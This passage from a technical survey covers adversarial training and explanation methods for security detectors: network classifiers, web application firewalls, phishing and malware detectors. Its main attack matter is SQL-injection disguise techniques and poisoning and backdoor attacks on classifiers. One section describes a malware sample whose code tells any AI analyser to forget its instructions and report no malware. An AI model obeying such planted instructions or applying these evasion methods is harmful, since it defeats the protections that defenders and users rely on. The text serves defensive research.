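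### Training on packets that could be sent

Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, generate training examples that correspond to valid packet sequences. Their system, PANTS, first uses an ordinary attack such as PGD to find a change that would mislead the classifier. A solver then searches for a packet sequence that stays close to that change and satisfies logical conditions describing how the classifier computes its features, what the attacker can do and what the protocol allows.

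Often no such sequence exists. PANTS therefore drops and restores parts of PGD's proposal, prioritising those that contribute most to misclassification. It found a valid sequence that fooled the classifier in a median of 35.3% of cases. This was 70% more often than one of the two earlier methods it was compared with, and twice as often as the other. The defender adds these examples to the training data, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

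Jin and Apostolaki report that this made classifiers 52.7% more robust without reducing their accuracy, and that the benefit extended to attackers with abilities that training had not considered. Ordinary PGD training lowered accuracy and improved robustness only slightly. That seems to contradict the botnet results, where PGD worked as well as a realistic attack. This may be because the botnet detectors had one dominant weakness that any gradient-based attack would find, whereas an attacker who edits packets can affect many features at once.

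The evidence on intrusion detection is less direct than the headline suggests. The main example is a classifier that gives online games and other real-time applications a faster route through the network, and the attacker is a developer whose app pretends to be a game. Before hardening, this attacker could fool three types of neural network 81 to 99.8% of the time. Mistaking another app for a game is a different problem from missing an intrusion, and the game example has no real equivalent of a false alarm that wastes an analyst's time. We also can't tell from a 52.7% improvement how many attacks still succeed.

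*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents an attack that only changes packet timing and inserts extra packets. The paper likewise recommends training on packet-level changes but leaves testing this to future work.

### Web application firewalls

The case for adversarial training is stronger for web application firewalls, which inspect requests to a website and block those that look malicious. ModSecurity, a widely used open-source firewall, has 62 rules for SQL injection. Each rule matches a suspicious pattern, such as the marks that begin a comment, and experts have given it a weight of 2 to 5. The firewall adds up the weights of the rules that match a request and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold.

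In *ModSec-AdvLearn*, Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023) kept the rules but used machine learning to choose their weights. They attacked the firewall with WAF-A-MoLE, a tool that makes random changes to an SQL injection and keeps those that lower the firewall's score. It can change letter case, spacing and comments, write numbers in a different notation, or add conditions that are always true, none of which changes what the database does. The tool had access to the score but not the weights, and could query the firewall up to 2,000 times.

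The tests used two datasets. One has a test set of 2,000 harmless and 2,000 malicious computer-generated queries. The other has 2,000 attacks and 5,000 legitimate requests based on real traffic. The table shows the share of attacks each firewall detects when it blocks 1% of harmless requests. For plain ModSecurity, it shows the result for the best of the four standard settings.

| Dataset | Detector | Ordinary attacks, before hardening | Disguised attacks, before | Ordinary attacks, after hardening | Disguised attacks, after |
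|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated queries | ModSecurity | 66.8% | 45.9% | – | – |
| Generated queries | Linear | 86.8% | 64.0% | 85.3% | 82.6% |
| Generated queries | Random forest | 87.0% | 64.3% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| Generated queries | SecSVM | 82.6% | 58.7% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| Real traffic | ModSecurity | 92.8% | 59.5% | – | – |
| Real traffic | Linear | 99.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Real traffic | Random forest | 99.6% | 87.5% | 99.7% | 95.1% |
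| Real traffic | SecSVM | 99.5% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% |

On the generated queries, disguising the attacks lowered the random forest's detection by 23 points before adversarial training and by only 2 afterwards. The training did not reduce detection of ordinary attacks. The reported 85% improvement in robustness is the relative difference between the adversarially trained random forest (84.9%) and plain ModSecurity (45.9%). Nearly half of that 39-point gap comes from learning the weights, and the rest from adversarial training.

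SecSVM, the linear detector that limits how large any single weight can be, shows that a defender can sometimes get much of the benefit without generating any attacks. Suppose an attacker can switch at most λ rules on or off. For a linear detector with weights w, the largest possible change in the score is

max over ‖δ‖₁ ≤ λ of δ · w = λ × (the largest weight in absolute value)

Training the detector to keep its largest weight small is therefore equivalent to adversarial training in feature space. On the real traffic, SecSVM caught 98.3% of disguised attacks before it had been trained on any, and training on them barely improved that rate. On the generated queries, it was less robust than the ordinary linear detector until the researchers retrained it. The formula assumes that attackers can switch any rule on or off independently, which real changes to an SQL command don't allow.

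Floris and colleagues also examined why the training worked for a linear detector. The original detector had placed most of its weight on the rules that WAF-A-MoLE avoided triggering, which made up more than a third of the total. Retraining moved weight to rules that the tool could not avoid and to rules that the tool's changes triggered by accident. These accidental matches are side-effect features like those Pierazzi and colleagues describe, and here they help the defender.

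These results are also a reason for caution, because the same tool produced the training and test attacks. The tool computed new disguises against each hardened detector, so the detector could not simply memorise old ones, but it may have learned to recognise traces the tool leaves. The Android results suggest that an attacker with different modifications could do much better, but the researchers did not test such an attacker.

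The false-positive rate matters more for a firewall than for a tool that only raises alerts. A firewall that blocks 1% of harmless requests would turn away 10,000 in every million, many of them from customers. Still, the method is easy to adopt, since a site's operators can copy the weights of a hardened linear detector directly into ModSecurity's existing rules.

### Phishing pages

Evidence on hardened phishing detectors is harder to interpret because later robustness tests mostly concern the detector's design. These tests often start from SpacePhish, a 2022 framework by Apruzzese and colleagues for altering the HTML of phishing pages. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) cites earlier work in which SpacePhish attacks reduced detection accuracy by up to 50%.

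SpecularNet analyses how the elements of a web page are nested. Its developers tested it on two datasets of SpacePhish pages and report that its accuracy stayed substantially higher than the earlier SpacePhish work would suggest. They attribute this to the detector's reliance on page structure, which they consider difficult to change without spoiling the page's appearance or usability. The result supports choosing features that attackers struggle to alter, but it does not show what adversarial training would add.

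The test also covers only attacks on HTML. It leaves out detectors that compare a page's appearance with the genuine site, because changes to the HTML alone barely affect them. But in Apruzzese and colleagues' study of a commercial detector, described earlier, the criminals had cropped, masked and blurred images. A detector could therefore resist every SpacePhish page and still miss the pages those criminals made.

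Adversarial training may have a particular drawback for phishing detectors, because phishing pages copy legitimate ones. A detector that learns to flag disguised copies may also flag a bank's real login page, like the legitimate messaging app in the earlier worked example. Training would then have to rely on evidence that the phisher cannot copy, such as the page's web address. Any test of a hardened phishing detector should therefore include the genuine pages that phishing pages imitate, and report how many the detector blocks.

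### Malware and web pages that give instructions

Attackers can evade detectors built on large language models in another way, called prompt injection. The model receives both its instructions and the file it is analysing as text, so an attacker can write instructions into the file that the model may follow. The attacker doesn't have to make the malware resemble harmless software.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample that someone in the Netherlands uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. Its code contained a message telling any AI model that read it to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had detected no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued their analysis.

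The sample seemed unfinished, and Check Point Research considered the message poorly written. The test therefore shows that two models resisted one crude attempt, but not how often better attempts would work. A successful attempt could also cause more than a missed detection, because some analysts let a model run commands on their computers while it examines malware.

*PhishAgent* (2024) reports a larger test, on 500 phishing pages, of a detector that examines both a page's HTML and its screenshot. Some attacks inserted misleading prompts into the HTML, the screenshot or both. Others tried to mislead the detector about the brand that a page was imitating. The brand attack did the most damage when applied to both HTML and screenshot, but it reduced performance by only about 4%. The paper attributes part of this robustness to a step in which the detector rechecks its conclusion. As with SpecularNet,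 the protection comes from the design. The attacks were on phishing pages alone, so the result concerns missed phishing rather than false alarms.

A defender who used adversarial training here would add malware containing such instructions to the training data. Covering enough of the possible wordings would be difficult, because an attacker can write the same instruction in another language, split it across several variables or present it as a note from the developer. Hardened Android detectors struggled with pieces of code that their training had left out, and there are far more ways to phrase an instruction than there were pieces of code. False alarms would also be a concern. A model that had learned to flag any text containing such a message would flag Check Point's article, which quotes the malicious message in full.

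Dyrmishi and colleagues' text experiments give some idea of what to expect, although their attack only replaced words with synonyms and gave the model no instructions. Training on realistic adversarial examples raised DistilBERT's robust accuracy on offensive tweets from 12% to 43%. This was the largest gain in any of their text tasks, but the model still misclassified more than half of the reworded tweets.

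## Does adversarial training protect against poisoned training data?

Poisoning happens before the detector is trained, so defenders need to treat it differently from attacks that disguise inputs to a finished detector. Adversarial training gives some protection if the labels are correct and the poisoner has made only changes that the attack used in adversarial training can also make. It gives little protection against false labels.

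### What happens to a false label

Adversarial training treats every label as correct. Suppose a poisoner gets the torch app into the training set with the label "harmless". In the form of adversarial training used for images, the attack alters every input, whatever its label. It looks for the version of the app that raises the loss most, which, given the "harmless" label, is the one that looks most malicious to the detector. It might add a second suspicious web address. The defender then trains the detector to give this version a low score too. If S, the set of allowed changes, lets the attack add any combination of ten components, one false label covers 1,024 versions of the app.

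Al-Dujaili and colleagues' procedure does not correct false labels either. It disguises only apps labelled "malicious", so it does not multiply the mistake when malware is labelled "harmless", but the model still learns from that one false example. It does multiply the opposite mistake, a harmless app labelled "malicious", which an attacker could cause through label spoofing (tricking antivirus engines into flagging the app).

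A single false label among thousands probably does little harm, because the correctly labelled examples counteract its effect on the detector. To do serious harm, an attacker needs many false labels or a trigger that appears in no other training data.

### When the labels are correct

A poisoner can also do damage without any false labels. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, study delusive attacks, in which the poisoner slightly alters correctly labelled training examples so that the model performs badly on ordinary inputs. They prove that adversarial training limits this damage:

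R_nat(f, D) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂)

Here D is the original data and D̂ is the poisoned version, in which no example has moved by more than a distance ε. R_nat is the model's average loss on inputs as given, and R_adv is its average loss when an attacker moves each input by up to ε to raise the loss as much as possible. The proof uses the fact that each original example lies within ε of its poisoned copy, so a model that correctly classifies every point within ε of the copy also classifies the original correctly.

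In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the poisoner could change every training image by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy when the training data was clean, but only 9.4 to 61.4% when it was poisoned by one of six attacks. One of the most damaging attacks just added a random pattern to every training image, using the same pattern for all images in a class. The network learned the patterns instead of the objects, so its accuracy on clean images fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing. With adversarial training, accuracy was between 82.8 and 86.7% under all six attacks. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, so the protection again depended on searching for damaging changes.

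However, adversarial training on clean data reached only 85.2% accuracy, so a defender whose data has not been poisoned would lose over nine percentage points by using it.

The guarantee also depends on choosing S correctly. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with images that each join a handwritten digit to a more complex photograph. Ordinary networks rely entirely on the digit, and when the researchers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing between two classes. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with small changes to the whole image, which didn't help. Tao and colleagues allowed unlimited changes to the digit and none to the photograph, and accuracy with scrambled digits rose to between 89 and 91%. However, they already knew which part of the image was misleading, which the victim of a real poisoning attack would not know.

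### Poisoning aimed at the hardening itself

A model can do well on ordinary inputs and still be easy to evade. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a poisoning attack that exploits this in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* The poisoner makes weak clues in the training data look stronger than they are, so that the adversarially trained model still relies on them.

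As an invented example, suppose a weak clue has an average value of 0.1 in malware and −0.1 in harmless files, and an evasion attacker can shift it by 0.2. In adversarial training on clean data, the simulated attack moves the clue from 0.1 to −0.1 in malware, so the model learns to ignore it. A poisoner can prevent this by raising the clue to 0.3 in the training malware and lowering it to −0.3 in the harmless files. The simulated attack can then only reduce the malware value from 0.3 to 0.1, so the model learns to rely on the clue. After deployment, real malware still has an average value of 0.1, which an attacker can shift to −0.1. With many such clues, the model becomes as easy to evade as one trained without adversarial training.

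On CIFAR-10, this attack reduced the hardened network's accuracy against a strong set of evasion attacks from 47.0% to 35.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. A defender who monitored only accuracy on ordinary images would think the new data had improved the model.

The remedy is to train against larger changes. In theory, training against changes of up to 2ε is always enough, because the poisoner moves an example by at most ε and the later evasion attack moves it by at most another ε. In the experiment, raising the limit from 8 brightness levels to 14 brought robust accuracy back to 48.6%, with 80.0% accuracy on ordinary images.

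The main results assume that the poisoner controls the whole training set. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy against a PGD attack was 50.6%, the same as with no poisoning. Accuracy fell to 47.0% when 40% were clean and to 37.6% when none were. Few attackers could alter most of an antivirus company's data, so this attack seems more dangerous for a defender who trains on a single dataset that someone else has prepared.

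### Why studies of backdoors disagree

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that adversarial training makes image classifiers easier to backdoor. They added a small sticker to 5% of the training images, all from the class the attacker wanted the model to predict, and left the labels correct. The table shows how often the sticker then made the model assign other images to that class.

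| Dataset | Backdoor success, ordinary training | Backdoor success, hardened | Clean accuracy, ordinary / hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1 / 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0 / 79.3% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4 / 55.5% |

Adversarial training also let attackers plant the backdoor with much less poisoned data. With 1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the sticker worked 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. The success rate of a one-pixel trigger rose from 31.1% to 69.8%.

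Weng and colleagues suggest that a hardened model learns to ignore faint patterns and rely more on features that small changes can't destroy. A sticker is such a feature because it changes a few pixels by a lot, while the training attack changes every pixel by a little. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, questioned whether "trade-off" was the best description (NeurIPS, 2020) and preferred the narrower claim that hardened models rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that always appear with the correct label. That claim seems better because it doesn't imply that every kind of hardening must make every backdoor worse.

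Later experiments support the narrower claim. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the trigger and the changes used in training. They tested the usual small changes in brightness, spatial changes that move pixels slightly instead of recolouring them, and both together. The table shows the success of two backdoors on CIFAR-10, although the poisoning differed slightly between experiments.

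| Trigger | No hardening | Hardened on brightness changes | Hardened on spatial changes | Hardened on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 100% | about 100% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Faint picture blended over the whole image | 98.5% | 4.6% | about 80% | 3.7% |

Adversarial training that moves pixels distorts a small patch used as a trigger, so the model cannot learn to depend on the patch's exact shape. A faint picture used as a trigger survives moved pixels but disappears under small changes in brightness. In each case, the training helped if its changes could damage the trigger.

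The size of the changes also mattered. When Gao and colleagues trained on brightness changes, the patch became more effective as they raised the limit on those changes to 12 levels, which agrees with Weng and colleagues' result. At 16 levels, the patch's success rate fell almost to zero, but clean accuracy also fell, to about 70%. Spatial training stopped the same backdoor with clean accuracy of about 84%.

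One result fits this explanation less well. When Weng and colleagues used a watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, hardening raised the trigger's success rate from 84.2% to 90.9%. The watermark may have been too strong for the training attack to erase, or the labels may have mattered, since Weng and colleagues kept the correct labels whereas Gao and colleagues relabelled the images that carried the faint picture.

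Training on both kinds of change reduced the average success of seven backdoors on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 2.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, average success fell from 97.9% to 5.5% and clean accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2%. Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which succeeded less than 3% of the time against a hardened model. It succeeded at most 48.7% of the time even against an undefended model, so the low success rate is weak evidence that a better adaptive attack would fail.

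### Training against poisons instead of disguises

The defender can also train the model against a simulated poisoning attack, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) do in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They split each training batch into two parts and choose a false label for the images in the first. A poisoning attack then alters the second part so that training on it would push the model to give the first part that false label. They train the model on both parts with their original labels, so that it learns to resist the attack.

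This worked well against targeted poisoning, in which the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image. For a model trained from scratch, one attack's success rate fell from 90% to 0%, and another's fell from 69.5% to 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the difference between 0% and 10% is two successes.

Against backdoors, the results again depended on which changes the defence made to the training images. Geiping and colleagues planted a small patch in 5% of CIFAR-10 training images, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo. Pasting random noise patches into images during training reduced the checkerboard's success rate from 69.9% to 29.8%, but the logo's only from 79.7% to 66.1%. Pasting in pieces of other training images reduced both to about 26%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The method closest to the min-max objective, which searched for the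 most damaging patch, hardly helped and took six hours instead of 17 minutes. The researchers think this search is too difficult.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, show in theory how adversarial training could reveal a backdoor as well as resist it. In their example, an attacker adds an inconspicuous mark to some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and puts them into a spam filter's training data. If the defender knows the set of possible marks, they can train the filter to match each email's label whichever of those marks is added to it. The filter must then classify marked spam as "spam" to fit the correctly labelled spam, but as "not spam" to fit the poisoned emails. With enough data, no filter of limited complexity can do both, so the training loss stays high and the defender knows that something is wrong. If the loss does become low, the filter is robust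 to all the marks.

A small experiment on MNIST agreed with the theory. The loss under attack rose with the share of poisoned images, and the models with a low training loss were also robust on new images.

This result is consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings because the assumptions differ. In the spam example, the labels are false and S includes the trigger, so the poison conflicts with the other data. Weng and colleagues' stickers appeared on correctly labelled images, and the training attack could neither add nor remove them, so the hardened model could learn the trigger without increasing its loss.

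### Would the protection carry over to malware?

Almost all of these experiments used images, where limiting changes in brightness roughly ensures that the object stays recognisable. Malware has no equivalent limit. A trigger can be a large block of unused code or a long string, because few people will look at it and the program still runs. A poisoner can also upload an entirely new file instead of altering an existing one. The guarantee from *Better Safe Than Sorry* applies only when each poisoned example lies close to a correctly labelled original, so it is of little use here.

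The principle that training must be able to produce the trigger still gives a fairly clear prediction for malware. In the earlier example of a small linear detector that flags apps scoring 1 or more, a poisoner could upload many harmless apps containing an odd string. All the labels are correct, but training gives the string a weight of −1.5 (the numbers are again invented). If the author of malware that scored 2.0 adds the string, the score falls to 0.5 and the detector doesn't flag it.

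If the training attack can also add that string, it will probably do so early on, because no other change lowers the score as much. The defender then trains on malware that contains the string and is labelled "malicious", so the string's weight rises towards zero. The poisoned apps still push the weight down, so the outcome depends on how many there are. If the string is missing from S, the attack never adds it and the backdoor remains. Hardening could even make the detector more dependent on the string, because it reduces the weights of the harmless-looking components that the attack does use.

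This is a prediction from the objective, not an experimental result, but backdoors for malware detectors exist. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) uses explanations, a defender's tool, to guide the poisoning. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) presents a selective backdoor, which works for only some inputs. Selectivity could defeat the search just described. If the string lowered the score only of the attacker's own malware, a training attack that added it to other programs would not lower their scores and would try something else.

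Control over the labels also differs. In most of the image experiments, the researchers decided which labels were false, whereas malware companies often take labels from antivirus engines they do not control. A defender may therefore face false labels, correctly labelled poisons and ordinary mistakes in the same dataset. Adversarial training would need a different S for each kind of altered input, and it would still leave the false labels in place.

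### Removing poisoned data

A more direct remedy is to find the poisoned examples and delete or relabel them before training the final model. Three well-known filters train a network on all the data and then examine its internal activity. Activation clustering divides the examples in each class into two groups and removes the suspicious group. Spectral signatures removes the examples that deviate most from the rest of their class. Deep k-NN compares each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours.

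Geiping and colleagues compared these filters with their own method on CIFAR-10. In the table, the targeted attack moves poisoned images close to one chosen image in the network's internal representation, and the backdoor attack uses the Firefox logo as its trigger.

| Defence | Success of targeted attack | Clean accuracy | Success of backdoor | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
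| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 86.8% | 80.4% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 83.9% | 77.4% |
| Deep k-NN | 75% | 91.9% | 77.0% | 91.0% |
| Training on simulated poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 25.6% | 91.2% |

Two of the filters stopped the targeted attack completely and had almost no effect on clean accuracy, a better result than any form of adversarial training in the comparison. The poisoned images were easy to find because so many were clustered around the same target. No filter made much difference against the backdoor, and two removed so many good images that clean accuracy fell by more than 11 points. These results are worrying because the researchers set up the filters with the exact number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know.

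Adversarial training may also make poisoned data harder to filter out. Weng and colleagues measured what share of the images removed by a filter were really poisoned. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the share was 81.6% with spectral signatures after ordinary training on falsely labelled poisons, and 50.1% after adversarial training on correctly labelled ones. With activation clustering, it fell from 100% to 48.2%. The correctly labelled poisons were all in one of CIFAR-10's ten equal classes and made up half of it, so removing images from that class at random would have done about as well. However, the comparison changed both the labels and the training method, so it doesn't show how much of the decline was due to adversarial training.

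The same confounding affects a more encouraging result from neural cleansing. This method tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, then retrains the model on images that carry the trigger but have varied labels, so it stops associating the trigger with one class. On ImageNet, it reduced the success of a complex watermark from 96.3% to 39.8% after ordinary training with false labels, and from 49.7% to 4.0% after adversarial training with correct labels. Weng and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with this kind of repair. For malware, the defender would have to reconstruct a trigger from thousands of possible features, and a selective backdoor would probably be harder to find.

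An attacker who knows the filter can design poisoned examples to evade it. Earlier work cited by Geiping and colleagues found that any score of how unusual an example is can also help the attacker make the poison look normal. Filters also generally assume that only a small part of the data is poisoned.

Manoj and Blum prove that, in their setting, filtering out poisoned data and training a model that resists the backdoor are nearly equivalent problems. A defender who can remove enough of the poison can train a resistant model, and one who can train such a model can use it to find the poison. The proof requires the poisoned share to be at most a third in one direction and a sixth in the other, and it does not cover correctly labelled backdoors. Still, it is a good reason to doubt that a training method can resist this kind of poison without at least indirectly identifying it.

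Security companies can also check provenance, meaning where each file and label came from. The VirusTotal case involved many variants of one ransomware file. A defender could have removed much of the poison without analysing the model by grouping near-identical uploads, limiting each group's influence on training and testing whether the files worked. A similar limit for each uploader would make it harder to supply enough files for a backdoor, although an attacker could open more accounts.

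These checks help less when a legitimate source is wrong. In label spoofing, a genuine antivirus engine produces the false label, so the label's provenance looks sound. Analysts could check a sample of the labels, but this would not expose a backdoor planted in correctly labelled samples.

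## Do explanations of a detector's decisions reveal attacks?

A backdoor changes which features a detector relies on, even when every label is correct. Explanation methods are meant to show which features those are. The most common kind, feature attribution, scores how much each feature contributed to a single decision. A defender could use these scores to find features the detector should not rely on, flag inputs whose explanations look abnormal, or judge whether an alert is genuine. None of these uses changes the detector's decision, so disguised malware still passes unless a person or another program acts on the explanation.

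### Explaining one verdict

The torch app's score of 0.7 came from its permission to send texts (1.2), its suspicious web address (0.9), its advertising component (−0.4) and the constant (−1.0).

The simplest attribution method uses the gradient of the score, which for a linear detector is each feature's weight. It therefore also gives −0.5 to each harmless-looking component that the app does not contain, which may confuse an analyst. A variant called Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so absent features get zero and the explanation lists only the weights 1.2, 0.9 and −0.4.

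After the attacker adds two of those components, the explanation becomes 1.2, 0.9, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.5. An analyst could easily see that three ordinary components were cancelling out two suspicious ones. But the score is now −0.3, so the detector raises no alert and probably nobody asks for an explanation.

Gradients describe only tiny changes, which can be misleading for a neural network. If either of two suspicious addresses is enough to push the score to its maximum, both gradients may be close to zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids this by starting from a neutral baseline x′, such as an app with no features, and adding up the gradients along a straight line to the real app x:

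rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here rᵢ is the attribution of feature i, f is the detector's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the app. For a linear detector with an all-zero baseline, the result equals Gradient×Input.

These methods need the model's internals, whereas LIME needs only its outputs. LIME removes random sets of features from the app, records the score of each altered version x̃ⱼ, and looks for the linear model g that minimises

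Σⱼ π(x̃ⱼ) × (f(x̃ⱼ) − g(x̃ⱼ))²

The factor π gives more influence to versions that are close to the original app, and the weights of g are the explanation. The formula in the survey *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)* (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022) also penalises complicated choices of g, which helps to keep the explanation readable.

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the features and the payout is the detector's score. With two features, A and B, the value of A is

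φ_A = ½[v(A) − v(none)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)]

where v is the score when only the features in brackets are known. The formula averages what A adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. Suppose a detector gives 0.1 to an app with neither the text permission (A) nor the suspicious address (B), 0.3 to one with only the permission, 0.2 to one with only the address, and 0.9 to one with both. For an app with both:

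φ_A = ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.45

φ_B = ½(0.2 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The two values add up to 0.8, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With more features, SHAP averages over every order in which they could be added. The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so general-purpose versions of SHAP usually estimate the values from a sample of them.

### Credit for features that the detector ignores

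This example treated an unknown feature as absent. SHAP usually averages over possible values instead. Interventional SHAP takes these values at random from other programs, while conditional SHAP takes them only from programs that match the known values.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) argue in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that SHAP explanations can mislead. Interventional SHAP may combine the byte statistics of a packed program with the strings of an unpacked one. The explanation then depends partly on how the detector scores programs that could not exist. Adversarial training has a similar problem with unrealizable examples.

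Conditional SHAP avoids such combinations but can give credit to a feature that the detector never uses. Suppose a detector ignores the text permission, and gives 0.9 to apps with the suspicious address and 0.1 to all others. A fifth of apps contain the address, so the average score is 0.26. Among apps with the permission, 60% contain the address, so their average is 0.58. For an app with both, the permission gets

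φ = ½(0.58 − 0.26) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.16

The permission gets this credit only because it helps to predict the address. If just 10% of apps with the permission contained the address, their average score would be 0.18 and the permission would get −0.04. The permission would then look like a sign of harmless software, although neither the detector nor the app had changed. A defender who compares explanations over time could therefore mistake ordinary concept drift for tampering.

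Mohseni and colleagues also prove that if m features carry the same information, conditional SHAP gives each of them 1/m of the credit, even when the detector uses only one. They tested this by adding exact copies of features to a dataset of Windows programs. When 20 features each had one copy, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, while accuracy stayed the same. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the shift by how decision trees choose between duplicates, which suggests that the researchers retrained them. If so, some of the credit may have moved because the new trees used the copies. Either way, an important feature can look minor when others duplicate it.

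### How far the methods agree

The choice of method also matters. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compares six methods on four neural networks. Two detect Android malware, one detects malicious PDF files, and one looks for vulnerabilities in source code. Besides the methods above, the paper tests LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network's layers while keeping the total constant, and LEMNA, which was designed for security and approximates the network with a mixture of linear models.

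To measure accuracy, they removed the features each method rated most relevant and recorded how much confidence the network still had in its original verdict. Removing the features picked out by a good explanation makes confidence fall quickly, so lower figures are better. To measure stability, they explained the same input three times and compared the top ten features, or the top 50 for the Android detector that reads raw code. The table shows averages over the four systems.

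| Method | Needs the model's internals | Confidence remaining (lower is better) | Top features shared between runs | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Yes | 0.43 | 100% | 0.3 |
| LRP | Yes | 0.45 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Gradients | Yes | 0.60 | 100% | 0.005 |
| LIME | No | 0.58 | 35% | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | No | 0.70 | 29% | 180 |
| SHAP | No | 0.82 | 28% | 4.8 |

LIME, LEMNA and SHAP are unstable, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for attacks. On the Android detector with DREBIN features, two SHAP explanations of the same app shared only about a quarter of their top ten features. If an explanation changed, a defender could not tell whether an attacker or the random sampling had caused it. More samples would probably help, and versions of SHAP that use the model's internals need not have this problem. The accuracy test is also imperfect, because it sets features to zero, which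 can produce inputs that match no real program.

LIME and SHAP sometimes returned nothing useful. They need some altered versions of an app to receive the opposite verdict from the original, but removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. For 69% of harmless apps with DREBIN features, fewer than 5% of the altered versions were classified as malicious. This makes it difficult to learn what a normal explanation of a harmless app looks like.

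Warnecke and colleagues recommend IG and LRP when the defender has access to the model, as the company that built a detector normally does. However, a method that gives the same explanation each time it is run on one file may still give different explanations for similar files. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that small changes to the input can change explanations even when they barely affect the detector's predictions. It proposes testing intrusion detectors for this by changing only continuous traffic features, and keeping only changes that leave the verdict the same and shift the detector's confidence by at most 0.05.

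### Finding features that the detector should not rely on

The best-supported use of explanations is to audit a detector before an attacker finds its weaknesses. Warnecke and colleagues found questionable features in all four systems. The PDF detector relied heavily on counts of JavaScript elements, which occurred in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. This is a sensible clue, but an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding or hiding JavaScript. The detector also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection with security. One Android detector treated the combination of touchscreen support, internet access and an entry in the app launcher as a sign that an app was harmless, although these features are common in malware too.

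The same kind of audit might have exposed Cylance's reliance on strings from a video game, if someone had explained the verdicts on the game's own files. After an audit, the defender can remove such features, collect better data or retrain the detector. This should make evasion harder, but only for attacks that use the weaknesses the audit finds.

An audit could also reveal some backdoors. In the earlier poisoning example, an odd string in many harmless apps ended up with a weight of −1.5, so it would dominate the explanation of every app that contained it. But the defender would have to look at harmless training apps to notice it, because a malicious app with the trigger raises no alert. A selective backdoor would be harder to find, because its trigger might get almost no credit in any app the defender had.

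Defenders can also learn from mistakes they already know about. Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the search behind evasion attacks for this purpose. For each misclassified connection x₀, they looked for the closest record x̂ that the detector would classify correctly:

minimise (x̂ − x₀)ᵀ Q (x̂ − x₀), subject to the detector giving x̂ the correct label

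Q lets the user decide how much a change in each feature counts. The difference between x₀ and x̂ is the explanation. On NSL-KDD, an old benchmark based on simulated traffic, the detector had mistaken some normal connections for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a machine with requests. These connections lasted zero seconds and came with many others to the same host, and few involved a successful login. An expert would also find those features suspicious. The detector had also missed some attacks because they had too few connection errors and too many successful logins to be classified as attacks.

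This method needs the correct label, so it helps diagnose a successful attack after someone has noticed it. Marino and colleagues keep each feature within the range seen in training but do not check that the features are consistent with each other, so x̂ may not correspond to any real connection.

### Evenly spread explanations and robustness

An attacker who can change only a few features should find it harder to evade a detector that relies on many of them. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested whether explanations could reveal this property without the computation needed to simulate attacks. One of their measures of evenness is

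E = 2/(m − 1) × [m − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(m))]

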